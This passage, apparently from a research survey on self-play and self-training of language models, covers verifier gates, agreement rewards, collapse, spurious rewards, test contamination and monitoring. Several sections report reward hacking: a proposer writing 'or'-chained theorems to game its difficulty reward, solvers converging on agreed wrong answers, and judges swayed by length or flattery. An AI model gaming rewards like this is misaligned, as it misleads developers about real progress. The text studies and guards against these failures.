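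Most of the gain came without training the proposer. An 8B model rose from 48.6% to 52.1% by learning from questions written by an untrained proposer, and to 53.7% with the full method. When Huang and colleagues removed the filter on agreement, the 4B model's average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2% to 26.7%, almost back to its starting level of 26.3%.

#### Language Self-Play

The 40.6% win rate for Language Self-Play counts ties separately, so a model compared with itself would win about a third of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of requests reached 40.9% with the same reward model. Kuba and colleagues therefore showed that self-written requests could work nearly as well as that dataset, but they still needed the Skywork reward model to judge the answers.

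The proposer's reward rises as the solver's average reward falls, with no cut-off for impossible requests. After 500 steps, it generated a sensible question about Montessori classrooms. By step 1,000 it generated a request for instructions for building a submarine that could dive to 100 metres with a small tank of air, and by step 1,500 a request for a new programming language written in under 1,000 characters.

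In some experiments the loop degenerated into what the researchers call "adversarial nonsense". With an earlier reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not they asked for code. Adding the model's own score to both roles' rewards helped, because the rubric gives points for clear requests as well as useful answers. Kuba and colleagues report that training could then continue effectively indefinitely. In the main test, though, the added score raised the win rate only from 40.1% to 40.6%. A later version of the work, also called *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, reports improvements in mathematics and coding too.

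#### Does a stronger judge give better training?

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and observed that systems improve more when they have a stronger verifier. This is plausible, but evidence from R-Zero doesn't clearly support it. Huang and colleagues trained the same four base models with R-Zero and Absolute Zero. R-Zero scored roughly one to three points higher on mathematics with all four, despite its less reliable judge. However, R-Zero trained the models on mathematics problems, while Absolute Zero trained them on problems about programs, and neither method was consistently better on general reasoning tests. To isolate the effect of the judge, researchers have to keep the task the same.

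### Seven runs with and without a gate

In May 2026, Pu and colleagues varied the rewards and the data gate separately while keeping the model and the task the same. The two runs described earlier, one with a gate and one without, belong to a set of seven that all started from Qwen3-4B-Base.

The model wrote a Python function and an input, then tried to predict the output. Its reward for the prediction was either 1 for matching the interpreter's output or the share of its 16 answers that agreed with the one being scored. If four of the 16 answers were the same, each of those four earned 0.25.

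The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's pass rate. The pass rate was measured against the interpreter's output in some runs and against the proposer's own claimed output in others. Unlike Absolute Zero's rule, this one gives the full reward for a problem that the solver never solves.

The gate accepted only programs that passed the same two checks as in Absolute Zero. Without it, any proposal in a readable format was accepted.

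The researchers repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. An expression such as MAX(x, SUB(y, 3)) always evaluates to exactly one whole number. This version avoids some complications of Python, including syntax the model has already seen and outputs that can change between runs.

| Proposer scored against | Solver scored against | Gate | Accuracy on Python | Accuracy on twin task |
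|---|---|---|---|---|
| true outputs | true outputs | on | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| true outputs | agreement | on | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| its own claimed outputs | agreement | on | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| true outputs | true outputs | off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| its own claimed outputs | true outputs | off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| true outputs | agreement | off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| its own claimed outputs | agreement | off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
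| *before training* | | | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |

On Python, the gate mattered far more than the rewards. Every run with the gate improved, and every run without it ended below 0.01. The same split appeared when the researchers tested the models on finding inputs and writing code.

The gate runs every program, however, so it is an external signal even when the rewards don't use the programs' true outputs. Runs with only this check on whether programs worked reached 0.67, and using the true outputs as rewards raised that only to 0.71. This is useful because a developer may be able to check that a problem is sound without being able to check its answer. But it doesn't show that a model can learn from its own agreement alone.

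It is less clear what the model learned. Some of the rise from 0.14 could have come from learning to format its answers properly, and none of the seven runs rewarded format alone, which would have helped measure that effect.

### Why true outputs didn't save the solver on Python

A solver rewarded for agreement can end up giving the same wrong answer every time, as happened with majority voting. Once all 16 answers are identical, they earn equal rewards, so the reward does not push the model away from them. In the two ungated Python runs that rewarded agreement, the difference between the agreement reward and true accuracy reached almost 1 within about 200 steps, which means the solver's answers nearly always agreed and were nearly always wrong.

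Solvers scored against true outputs also failed, which is more surprising. Pu and colleagues blame programs with no stable output. For example, a program that turns a set of words into a list can return a different order each time Python starts. The interpreter records one order, and a solver that predicts another equally possible order gets no reward. Without the gate, such programs filled the training data, so even a reward based on the interpreter's actual output carried little information.

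The twin language doesn't allow programs like that. Every expression it accepts has one value, so the gate has less to filter out. A solver scored against those values receives a correct reward with or without a gate, and its accuracy stayed close to its starting level in both runs. The reward for agreement still didn't depend on the right values, and the solver trained on it got worse.

This is good evidence that rewarding agreement can cause collapse even when every problem has a clear answer. The evidence about the gate is weaker. Each score on the twin task comes from 150 test expressions, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.06. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are too large to attribute to chance, but the gated runs' gains of 0.07 to 0.10 could be due to chance, so those runs may not have learned much. The twin task also removes several complications of Python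 at once, so it can't show which one made the solvers scored against true outputs fail on Python.

Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested was sufficient without the gate. That is true of their Python runs, but on the twin task a reward based on true outputs prevented collapse without the gate.

### A better-informed proposer can speed up collapse

In the ungated Python runs with agreement rewards, a proposer whose reward depended on true outputs made the solver collapse in fewer steps, although one might expect it to do less damage. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox.

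Their explanation is that such a proposer writes clean, well-structured programs, and the solver can quickly settle on a shared answer to those. The proposer's access to true outputs affects which problems the solver sees but not the solver's reward, so the solver gets no closer to the right answers. When the researchers turned the gate on and kept both rewards the same, accuracy reached 0.67.

The formula suggests another weakness. Once the solver is always wrong, every problem has a true pass rate of zero and earns the proposer the full reward. The reward then no longer pushes the proposer to write different problems, including ones that would help the solver recover.

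The paradox needs more evidence, because it concerns how fast two runs collapsed and the researchers report no repeat runs. On the twin task, the ungated solver ended with higher accuracy when the proposer's reward used true outputs (0.38) than when it didn't (0.18). The safer conclusion is that giving the proposer better information doesn't make up for a solver reward that doesn't depend on whether answers are correct.

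### Letting some bad programs through

Pu and colleagues also tested a leaky gate, which let each failed program through with a fixed probability. They tried seven leak rates, rewarding the solver for agreement and basing the proposer's reward on its own claims.

Accuracy on predicting outputs was 0.674 when no failed programs entered the training data, 0.668 when 5% of them did, and 0.651 at 20%, but it fell to 0.004 at 40%. These leak rates are the share of failed programs that were admitted, not their share of the training data. If half of all proposals failed, a 40% leak would make failed programs about 29% of the admitted data.

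The failure was visible in the training data much earlier than in the accuracy tests. At a 5% leak, the gap between agreement and true accuracy on training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Averaging several kinds of test also hid the failure. At a 40% leak, the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, even though the model had lost almost all ability to predict outputs.

The researchers then asked whether a model could tolerate leakage once training had become stable. They kept the gate strict for 150 steps before letting in 5% of failed programs. The run matched the strict one until step 400, but by step 500 its accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strict run. This is surprising because the run that leaked 5% from the start ended at 0.668. Leakage may do more harm later in training, or runs may simply vary this much. Either way, a strict gate is the safest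 choice based on these results.

### Valid problems that teach nothing

An interpreter can reject a broken program, but it doesn't measure whether a working one is useful for training. A proposer can therefore exploit its reward even when a verifier checks every answer.

*CS224R Final Report*, a Stanford student project, describes a small experiment in which a proposer wrote arithmetic puzzles and a program checked the solver's answers. With only a weak bonus for variety, the proposer ended up writing puzzles at a single, hard difficulty level. The solver got steadily worse during training and averaged 40.5%, compared with 59.0% for ordinary training on a fixed set of puzzles.

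Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied the problem in much longer runs, using formal mathematics in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. They started with 3,323 theorem statements and a 7B model already trained to write Lean proofs. For each theorem that the solver hadn't yet proved, the proposer wrote an easier, related one. The solver then tried to prove both, with eight attempts at each.

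The proposer received no reward for a theorem that the solver never proved or that was among the easiest 30% of its batch. For any other theorem, the reward was 1 minus the pass rate. The proposer learned to exploit this rule, which resembles Absolute Zero's.

After about four million attempted proofs, the proposer began writing long theorems whose conclusions joined many claims with "or". To prove "A or B or C", the solver only has to prove one claim, but it has to find one that it can prove. That probably made these theorems an easy way for the proposer to get a pass rate that was low but above zero. Eventually more than 80% of the proposer's theorems had such conclusions, compared with less than 10% of the original ones, and conclusions were nearly ten times as long. According to its reward, the proposer was producing more theorems that the solver could learn from, but they were less useful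 for proving the original theorems.

### Adding a judge for the problems

Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the Guide, which scores each new theorem on how relevant it is to the unsolved one and how clearly it is written. The Guide is a copy of the starting model, changed only by some early training in how to format its scores. They multiply the Guide's score by the reward for difficulty, so a theorem of the right difficulty still earns little if the Guide gives it a low score.

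Suppose the solver proves each of two theorems in one of eight attempts, so each has a difficulty reward of 0.875. If the Guide scores one 0.9 for being clear and relevant and the other 0.1 for being tangled, the proposer receives about 0.79 for the first and 0.09 for the second.

With the Guide, the proposer's theorems stayed close to the originals in length and form. The researchers estimated from fitted curves that the full method would eventually prove 67.1% of the original theorems, compared with 65.5% without the Guide. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, so this 1.6-point gain is only just large enough to take seriously. In another run, they removed the Guide and also stopped giving the proposer an unsolved theorem to work from. The proposer still produced plenty of difficult theorems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the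 original set. Giving the proposer an unsolved theorem therefore seems to matter more than judging the style of what it writes.

Freezing the proposer is a simpler way to stop it from exploiting its reward. Training with a frozen proposer beat ordinary reinforcement learning, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer wrote. Training the proposer worked better than freezing it, even without the Guide.

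The full method's final estimate was 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. After 6.3 million attempted proofs, the 7B model had proved more of the theorems than a related 671B model did in four attempts at each. However, the smaller model had practised on these theorems, and its total included every one it had ever proved. The result shows what long practice on a fixed set of problems can achieve, but not that the smaller model is generally better.

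Despite its name, self-guidance used a lot of outside information. People supplied the original theorems, and Lean checked every proof. The model made the Guide's judgments, but the researchers told it which flaws to look for. During a long test run, they read the proposer's theorems and adjusted the Guide's instructions whenever they saw a new flaw.

### The solver can starve the proposer

A good proposer reward can also fail because of the solver. If training makes the solver give nearly the same answer every time, almost every problem ends up with a pass rate of 0 or 1. The proposer then gets no reward for those problems and can't learn what to write next.

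Bailey and colleagues saw this when they trained the solver with CISPO, one of a widely used family of methods that compare answers within a group. Adding the proposer and Guide gave essentially no improvement over CISPO alone. They had more success with a simpler rule, which trained the solver only on correct proofs of theorems it proved in at most half of its attempts. The solver's proofs stayed varied, and the proposer kept getting useful rewards. They suggest that a KL penalty or a bonus for variety might make CISPO work too.

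This creates a difficulty for agreement rewards, which are designed to push the solver towards a single answer. In R-Zero, the proposer has to keep finding new questions that the solver answers inconsistently, while training teaches the solver to answer the previous ones consistently.

### Other ways to keep problems useful

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), an earlier system for proving theorems, trained its proposer on conjectures that the solver could only just prove. In Bailey and colleagues' tests, their method overtook STP after about a million attempted proofs. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes SPICE, in which the proposer writes questions about existing documents and the source text is used to supervise the solver. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver's answers vary by the right amount, so difficulty still affects the reward, but the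 documents limit what the proposer can ask about.

Another possible remedy is to train a population of models. AlphaStar's league kept its main players from relying on one style by training them against opponents with different goals, and using several proposers might give a solver more varied problems. But if the proposers all earned the same reward for barely solvable theorems, they could all learn to write long chains of "or". Some would need a different goal, such as writing theorems that help the solver prove a particular target.

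## Measuring real gains and deciding when to stop

A proposer and solver can keep earning high rewards while the solver gets no better at anything users want, so a developer has to test the model on problems with known answers to tell whether training worked. Even then, a higher score may only mean that the model has become more reliable at problems it could already solve, that it has memorized the test, or that it is one of the models whose scores rise after almost any training.

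### More reliable or more capable

Suppose two models attempt the same ten problems. Model A has a 0.2 chance of solving each problem on every attempt. Model B always solves the same four and never solves the other six.

| Attempts per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.40 |

Model B's pass@1 is twice Model A's, but Model A scores higher with three or more attempts. If training turned A into B, pass@1 would double, but the model would no longer solve six problems that it could sometimes solve before. Sharpening can cause this when the model's most likely answer is right on four problems and wrong on six.

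To estimate pass@k, researchers usually draw $n$ answers to a problem, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the $c$ correct ones. They then compute the chance that $k$ answers picked from those $n$ include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them with many. The paper concludes that such training elicits no new reasoning abilities.

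*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) ran the same test on Absolute Zero's 3B and 7B coding models. Self-play again helped at small $k$. The base models did better at large $k$, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so self-play may have preserved most of what the base models could do.

A longer experiment produced a different pattern. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran a bare self-training loop for 15 rounds, grading its answers against the true ones. They then tested several checkpoints on 500 held-out mathematics problems:

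| Round | pass@1 | pass@8 | Distinct correct solutions per problem, out of eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Pass@1 and pass@8 both rose until round 4 and then fell together, so the model lost variety without becoming more reliable. If the loop had only sharpened the model, pass@1 should have kept rising while pass@8 fell.

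### Does pass@k measure a limit?

Chae and colleagues argue that self-play can't produce solutions outside the base model's range. Taken strictly, this rules out very little, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. An untrained Go network that plays at random could, with extraordinary luck, play a perfect game, but people still agree that AlphaGo Zero learned something. The practical question is whether a solution is likely enough to turn up during training.

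Lucky guesses are another problem at large $k$. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would have a pass@256 of about 23%. A base model's score at large $k$ therefore includes some right answers reached by bad reasoning.

Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability on longer tasks. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 20% of the time, it finishes about once in ten million attempts. At 90% per step, it finishes 35% of the time.

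The training objective matters too, since rewarding single answers does nothing to preserve a second approach. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) instead rewards success within a group of attempts, and reports larger improvements over the base model than ordinary training produced. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models by giving them a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond their limit. This is good evidence against a general limit on reinforcement learning, but the guidance was an external signal, so the result doesn't show that a closed loop could do the same.

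*GASP* (2026) found that self-play on programming problems worked better when real data guided it. The guided models beat models trained with Absolute Zero on both pass@1 and pass@20.

### Gains from meaningless rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether its answers were right. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose sharply. The original version of the paper by Shao and colleagues gives these gains:

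| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Format only | 13.8 |

Majority-vote rewards produced a gain of 27.1 points, but random rewards produced 21.4, so researchers who tested only the majority vote would have given it too much credit. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Even Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

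Shao and colleagues attribute this to the training method's limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability, for example to 1.2 times its previous value. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach that limit, while one at 0.02 reaches it at 0.024. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but the limit mostly restrains unlikely tokens, so the model's existing tendencies grow stronger. Qwen, for example, tends to reason in the style of computer code, which happens to help it with mathematics.

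Others doubt that this effect is large enough. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that with random rewards, the limit mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. A rival explanation is that random rewards harm strong models less, because strong models give fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested that explanation on newly generated arithmetic problems with two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model. One came from the end of ordinary pretraining and the other from shortly afterwards, when the training data included more task-focused text. They trained each checkpoint 16 times on each of two sets of answers, using the same answers and the same random rewards for both checkpoints. The earlier checkpoint gained an average of 0.6 points from one set and 2.9 from the other, while the later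 one gained 4.5 and 13.7. Since the answers were the same, the difference between checkpoints must come from something about the starting model, not the quality of the answers.

In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. Meaningless questions can't teach arithmetic, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had.

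The best runs make random rewards look more useful than they are. One run of the later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain from the same set of answers was only 4.5 points. A developer without labels wouldn't know which run to keep. Picking the best run by its test score uses information about correctness that the random rewards didn't contain.

The control for this problem is to train the same model separately with random rewards and with format-only rewards, using the same number of steps and several random seeds. Only gains beyond those runs are evidence that the method's own reward helps. Repeating the comparison on a second model family shows whether the result is specific to the first.

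### Test problems the model has seen

Qwen's gains may also come from memory. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each test problem and counted how often they completed the rest word for word:

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
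| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems. On LiveMathBench, which appeared after the model, that figure was 2.0%.

Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that meaningless rewards succeed because of contamination, the presence of test problems in the pretraining data. Mao and colleagues' gains on generated problems show that contamination can't be the whole explanation. But the two papers' results differ less than their conclusions do, because Mao and colleagues' runs also varied widely and mostly gained little.

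This also affects how to interpret results from confidence rewards. The RENT experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500 and AMC. Given the first 60% of each problem, the base version of that model could complete 21% and 34% of them, respectively. The random-reward run in the same comparison could have benefited from the same memorization but gained only 2.6 points on average, so memorization alone probably doesn't explain RENT's larger gain.

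A developer can check for contamination with the same truncated problems, and can avoid most of it by testing on problems written after the model's release or generated by a program. The truncated problems detect only verbatim memorization, so a model that passes may still have been trained on paraphrases or solutions.

An unfairly low starting score can also make a model seem to improve more than it did. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH-500 with the official chat format than without it. Much of the apparent improvement from training only brought the model up to the score it could already reach with a plain prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked for this problem by comparing the scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the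 original has a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

### Training repeatedly on generated text

In some self-training, a model generates text, trains on it and repeats the process without any reward. Researchers often report *model collapse* in this kind of training, in which rare material disappears. Suppose a fact appears in one text in 1,000 and the model generates 1,000 texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case the next round of training includes no example of it.

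Shumailov and colleagues reported model collapse in *Nature* in 2024. Other researchers found that mixing in real data, or keeping it alongside the generated data, can stabilize training. Many of the experiments that found collapse used small models, while reports of self-improvement usually came from larger models trained on carefully selected data.

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, therefore tested simple self-training on the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo-2. In each round, the model generated a billion tokens and trained on them. The table gives the average score on six question sets and the *perplexity* on the original training text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. In these runs, the model started each text from an empty prompt:

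| Rounds | 7B score | 7B perplexity | 13B score | 13B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9 | 11.04 | 65.3 | 9.61 |
| 1 | 59.5 | 11.34 | 64.5 | 9.32 |
| 2 | 58.9 | 11.65 | 64.2 | 9.96 |
| 3 | 58.6 | 11.84 | 63.6 | 10.24 |

The decline is small, and steady except for a brief improvement in the 13B model's perplexity. When Nakamura and colleagues instead trained on a billion tokens of real text from OLMo-2's later training, the 7B model's score rose to 60.6 and the 13B model's stayed at 65.3. The decline therefore came from the generated text rather than the training settings.

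They also had the 7B model generate three times as much text as it needed, and kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity under that same model. After one round, the scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 respectively. The best filter prevented the loss but produced no gain. This is unsurprising, because text that the model predicts easily may still be wrong.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest that successful self-improvement depends on people designing the selection process. Their results fit that view but don't test it, since they never ran such a process. Wang and colleagues' 15-round runs provide some evidence. Their bare loop, without selection, peaked at 43.0% and ended at 28.9%. STaR, an older method that trains on filtered solutions, peaked at 45.4% and ended at 36.4%. R-Diverse, a variant of R-Zero that tries to keep its problems varied, peaked at 49.9% and ended at 45.5%.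 These methods also differ in other ways, but better selection probably delayed and reduced the decline without preventing it.

### Collapse with a reliable grader

A correct reward doesn't prevent collapse either. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on programming problems and used a program to check every answer. In one long run, the 7B model's pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Penalties for moving away from earlier weights didn't prevent the collapse.

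Lin then ran chains of ten short training runs, each lasting 20 steps and starting where the previous one ended. With a basic learning rule, the 7B model finished at 11.8%. Adding a simple early-stopping rule raised that to 22.2%. Under this rule, each new run started from the previous run's best checkpoint and was limited to three steps more than that checkpoint had needed. For example, if a run peaked at step 12, the next run lasted 15 steps. GRPO, a learning rule that compares answers within a group, reached 20.7% without early stopping.

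Each of these averages comes from only three to five chains. Combining GRPO with early stopping averaged 17.0% because one of its three chains collapsed at the end. The timing of the drop is more useful than the ranking, because in a 20-step run the drop typically began around step 17, and a check at the end would come too late to prevent it.

### Learnable information gain

Wang and colleagues propose a way to detect that a loop has stopped teaching the model anything, without using labels. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measure how well it predicts the next round's. Let $\bar\ell_{t-1}(D)$ be the average negative log-probability per token that the small model from round $t-1$ gives to the data $D$. The *learnable information gain* of round $t$ is

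$$C_t = \bar\ell_{t-1}(D_t) - \bar\ell_{t-1}(D_{t-1})$$

If the small model predicts old text at a cost of 1.20 per token and new text at 1.35, the gain is 0.15. If the small model matched the previous round's distribution $p_{t-1}$ exactly, this would equal

$$C_t = D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) + H(p_t) - H(p_{t-1})$$

where the entropy $H$ measures how varied a round's data is.

Despite its name, the measure detects unfamiliar text, whether or not it is worth learning. Suppose two kinds of solution were equally common in the last round, and one now makes up 80%. The small model assigns each kind a probability of 0.5, so both rounds score the same and the gain is zero, even though the data has become less varied. If the model being trained started writing a new kind of nonsense, the gain would rise. A low value is therefore a reasonable warning, but a high value doesn't show that the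 model is improving.

The stopping rule ends training when the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds. Wang and colleagues applied it to records of six methods, each run for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Stopping rule | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always use round 15 | 39.0% |
| Low information gain for two rounds | 46.3% |
| No improvement on labelled problems for two rounds | 47.0% |
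| Best checkpoint, chosen using the test | 47.2% |

In all six runs, the gain first fell below the threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. A labelled set still worked slightly better, so the measure is most useful when labels are unavailable. The drop can also come too late when the task changes. In a run that switched from mathematics to programming, it came two rounds after the peak, and retraining the small model on the new task fixed the delay.

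They also use the measure to give unfamiliar examples more weight in training. The stopping rule alone raised average accuracy on seven mathematics tests from 50.2% to 52.5%, more than the weighting alone, which raised it to 51.3%. Using both raised it to 53.6%.

Their theory of why loops stop improving is less convincing. They prove that a loop which uses only the current model and random noise can't gain information about a target ability. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) had already argued that loops stagnate for lack of learnable information. But as Mao and colleagues point out, the answer to a mathematics problem already follows from the question, so a model can improve by getting better at working it out. The proof also doesn't explain the bare loop's decline, because it excludes the true answers that loop used.

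### Transfer and trustworthiness

Gains on the training task may not carry over to anything else. Lin found that they didn't carry over to harder held-out problems or to problems in languages other than English, whichever training method he used. But Absolute Zero improved at mathematics by practising on programs. There isn't yet a reliable way to predict whether gains will carry over.

Yu and colleagues list transfer and trustworthiness among their main concerns, but they didn't run a transfer experiment. Their survey found that self-play research concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, so there is little evidence about essays or scientific ideas. They did measure how easily judges are misled, using 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone favoured the worse answer. Without a rubric, nine models chose the better answer only 36% to 54% of the time on average, compared with 50%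 for guessing. With a rubric, they scored 64% to 84%. The examples were chosen to be misleading, so accuracy on ordinary examples should be higher, but a training loop tends to produce such misleading cases.

They also warn that self-play could reinforce unsafe reasoning, and that someone could corrupt the loop by tampering with its data or judge. They give arguments for these risks but do not test them. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which an isolated society of self-training agents gradually lost its safety training, which is a reason to monitor safety even when the task is unrelated to safety.

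### A monitoring procedure

Before training starts, a developer should set aside two sets of labelled problems that never enter the training loop, one for deciding when to stop and one for measuring the final result. With 500 problems and one answer to each, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a developer who uses smaller sets will miss most real changes. Testing every checkpoint on the same problems makes changes easier to detect.

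At each check, the model answers every problem in the first set 16 times. The developer scores these answers against the labels and again with the training reward. Scoring the same answers both ways keeps a difference in difficulty between the training problems and the test from being mistaken for reward hacking. The developer also uses these answers to calculate pass@16 and count the distinct correct solutions.

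The developer also runs a fixed collection of tests on abilities outside the training task, including safety. An invented run might look like this:

| Check | Training reward | True accuracy | pass@16 | Distinct correct solutions | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 2.6 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 2.6 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 2.3 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 1.8 | 0.57 |
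| 4 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 1.3 | 0.52 |

The reward rises throughout, but the gap between it and true accuracy grows from 0.12 to 0.48. Between checks 2 and 3, accuracy doesn't change, while pass@16 falls by six points. Someone watching only accuracy might reasonably continue training.

A simple stopping rule is to end training after two checks without an improvement in true accuracy and return to the best checkpoint. Here that means stopping at check 4 and keeping check 2. A second rule can stop training sooner if scores on the outside tests fall by more than a margin set in advance. With a margin of three points, training would stop at check 3. A fall in variety or a widening gap is a reason to check more often. Lin's results suggest checking every few steps, at least for training that improves as quickly as his did.

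These rules use labels, even though the training may be described as label-free. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026), for example, stops its unsupervised runs at their peak validation accuracy. That is sensible, but it means the reported model is chosen partly using labels. The chosen checkpoint's score on the first set will also be slightly too high, because which checkpoint scores best depends partly on luck. The developer should therefore use the second set only once, after choosing a checkpoint, and compare its score with those of the original model and the random-reward runs on the same problems.

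## Adding external signals where self-judging is weak

In the monitoring procedure above, labelled problems only determine when training stops and which checkpoint to keep. A developer can also put outside information into the training itself, to correct mistakes that the model would otherwise keep rewarding. The options differ in cost and in the mistakes they can correct:

| Signal | Main cost | Error it can correct | Error it leaves |
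|---|---|---|---|
| A small set of human judgments | People's time, especially experts' | A judge that ranks answers differently from people | Mistakes that people miss too, and answers unlike the ones they judged |
| Written principles | A few pages of careful writing | Missing or badly chosen criteria | A judge that misapplies the criteria |
| A verifier | Building the checker; each check is then cheap | Wrong verdicts on anything it can check | Qualities it can't check |
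| A collection of documents | Choosing the documents, which often already exist | Made-up answers and repetitive problems | Errors in the documents, or in how the model reads them |
| A separate judge | Running a second model on every answer | Mistakes peculiar to the model in training | Mistakes both models make, and biases that training can exploit |

Human judgments and principles can cover almost any task, while verifiers cover only a few. The human effort required also depends on whether people have to do new work for each task. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the correct answer to one problem from human judgments used to train a reusable judge. The judge can score any number of new answers, but the researchers warn that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence.

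### Principles from people, preferences from a model

Constitutional AI is a training method in which people write principles and a model picks the answers that best follow them. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Constitutional AI* (2022), mainly to replace human labels for harmlessness.

In the method's first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It criticizes each reply using one of 16 principles, then rewrites it, and the researchers train a model to imitate the rewritten replies. In the second stage, that model writes two replies to each prompt, and a language model estimates which fits a randomly chosen principle better. The researchers train a separate preference model on these estimates, and it supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. Preferences about helpfulness still come from people.

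Judges that reasoned before choosing tended to be almost certain of their choice. Training on these extreme confidence estimates produced extreme replies, so the researchers limited the estimates to between 40% and 60%. CREAM later similarly softened the labels to deal with overconfident preferences.

In the original comparison, paid workers found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels, at a given level of helpfulness. However, the workers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, which counted against the models trained on human labels because they often refused to engage with a question. The result showed that a model could supply useful preferences about harmlessness in 2022, but not how well current models apply principles to other tasks.

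A written principle can give the judge a criterion it lacked, such as not helping someone hurt a third person. But a judge that doesn't recognize that a recipe is dangerous will still approve it.

Developers still use preferences like these. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic says its Claude models use a much longer constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of responses. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, says on its Kimi website that its 2025 model Kimi K2 acts as its own critic on tasks such as writing research reports. Neither statement shows how much these preferences improve the final model.

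### Correcting Kimi K2's critic with checkable tasks

Moonshot first used a mixture of public and in-house preference data to teach K2 to judge answers. During reinforcement learning, K2 wrote several answers to a request and compared them in pairs using a set of rubrics. The main rubrics covered clarity, conversation and objectivity. Others blocked tricks that might win over a judge, such as opening with praise for the user's question or explaining why the answer was good. People also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of request.

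K2 also trained on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming, and Moonshot used its latest attempts at those tasks to keep updating the critic. For example, if K2 writes two programs and only the second passes its tests, but the critic preferred the first because its explanation was more fluent, the test results can correct that preference. The hope is that the critic will then judge essays more accurately too.

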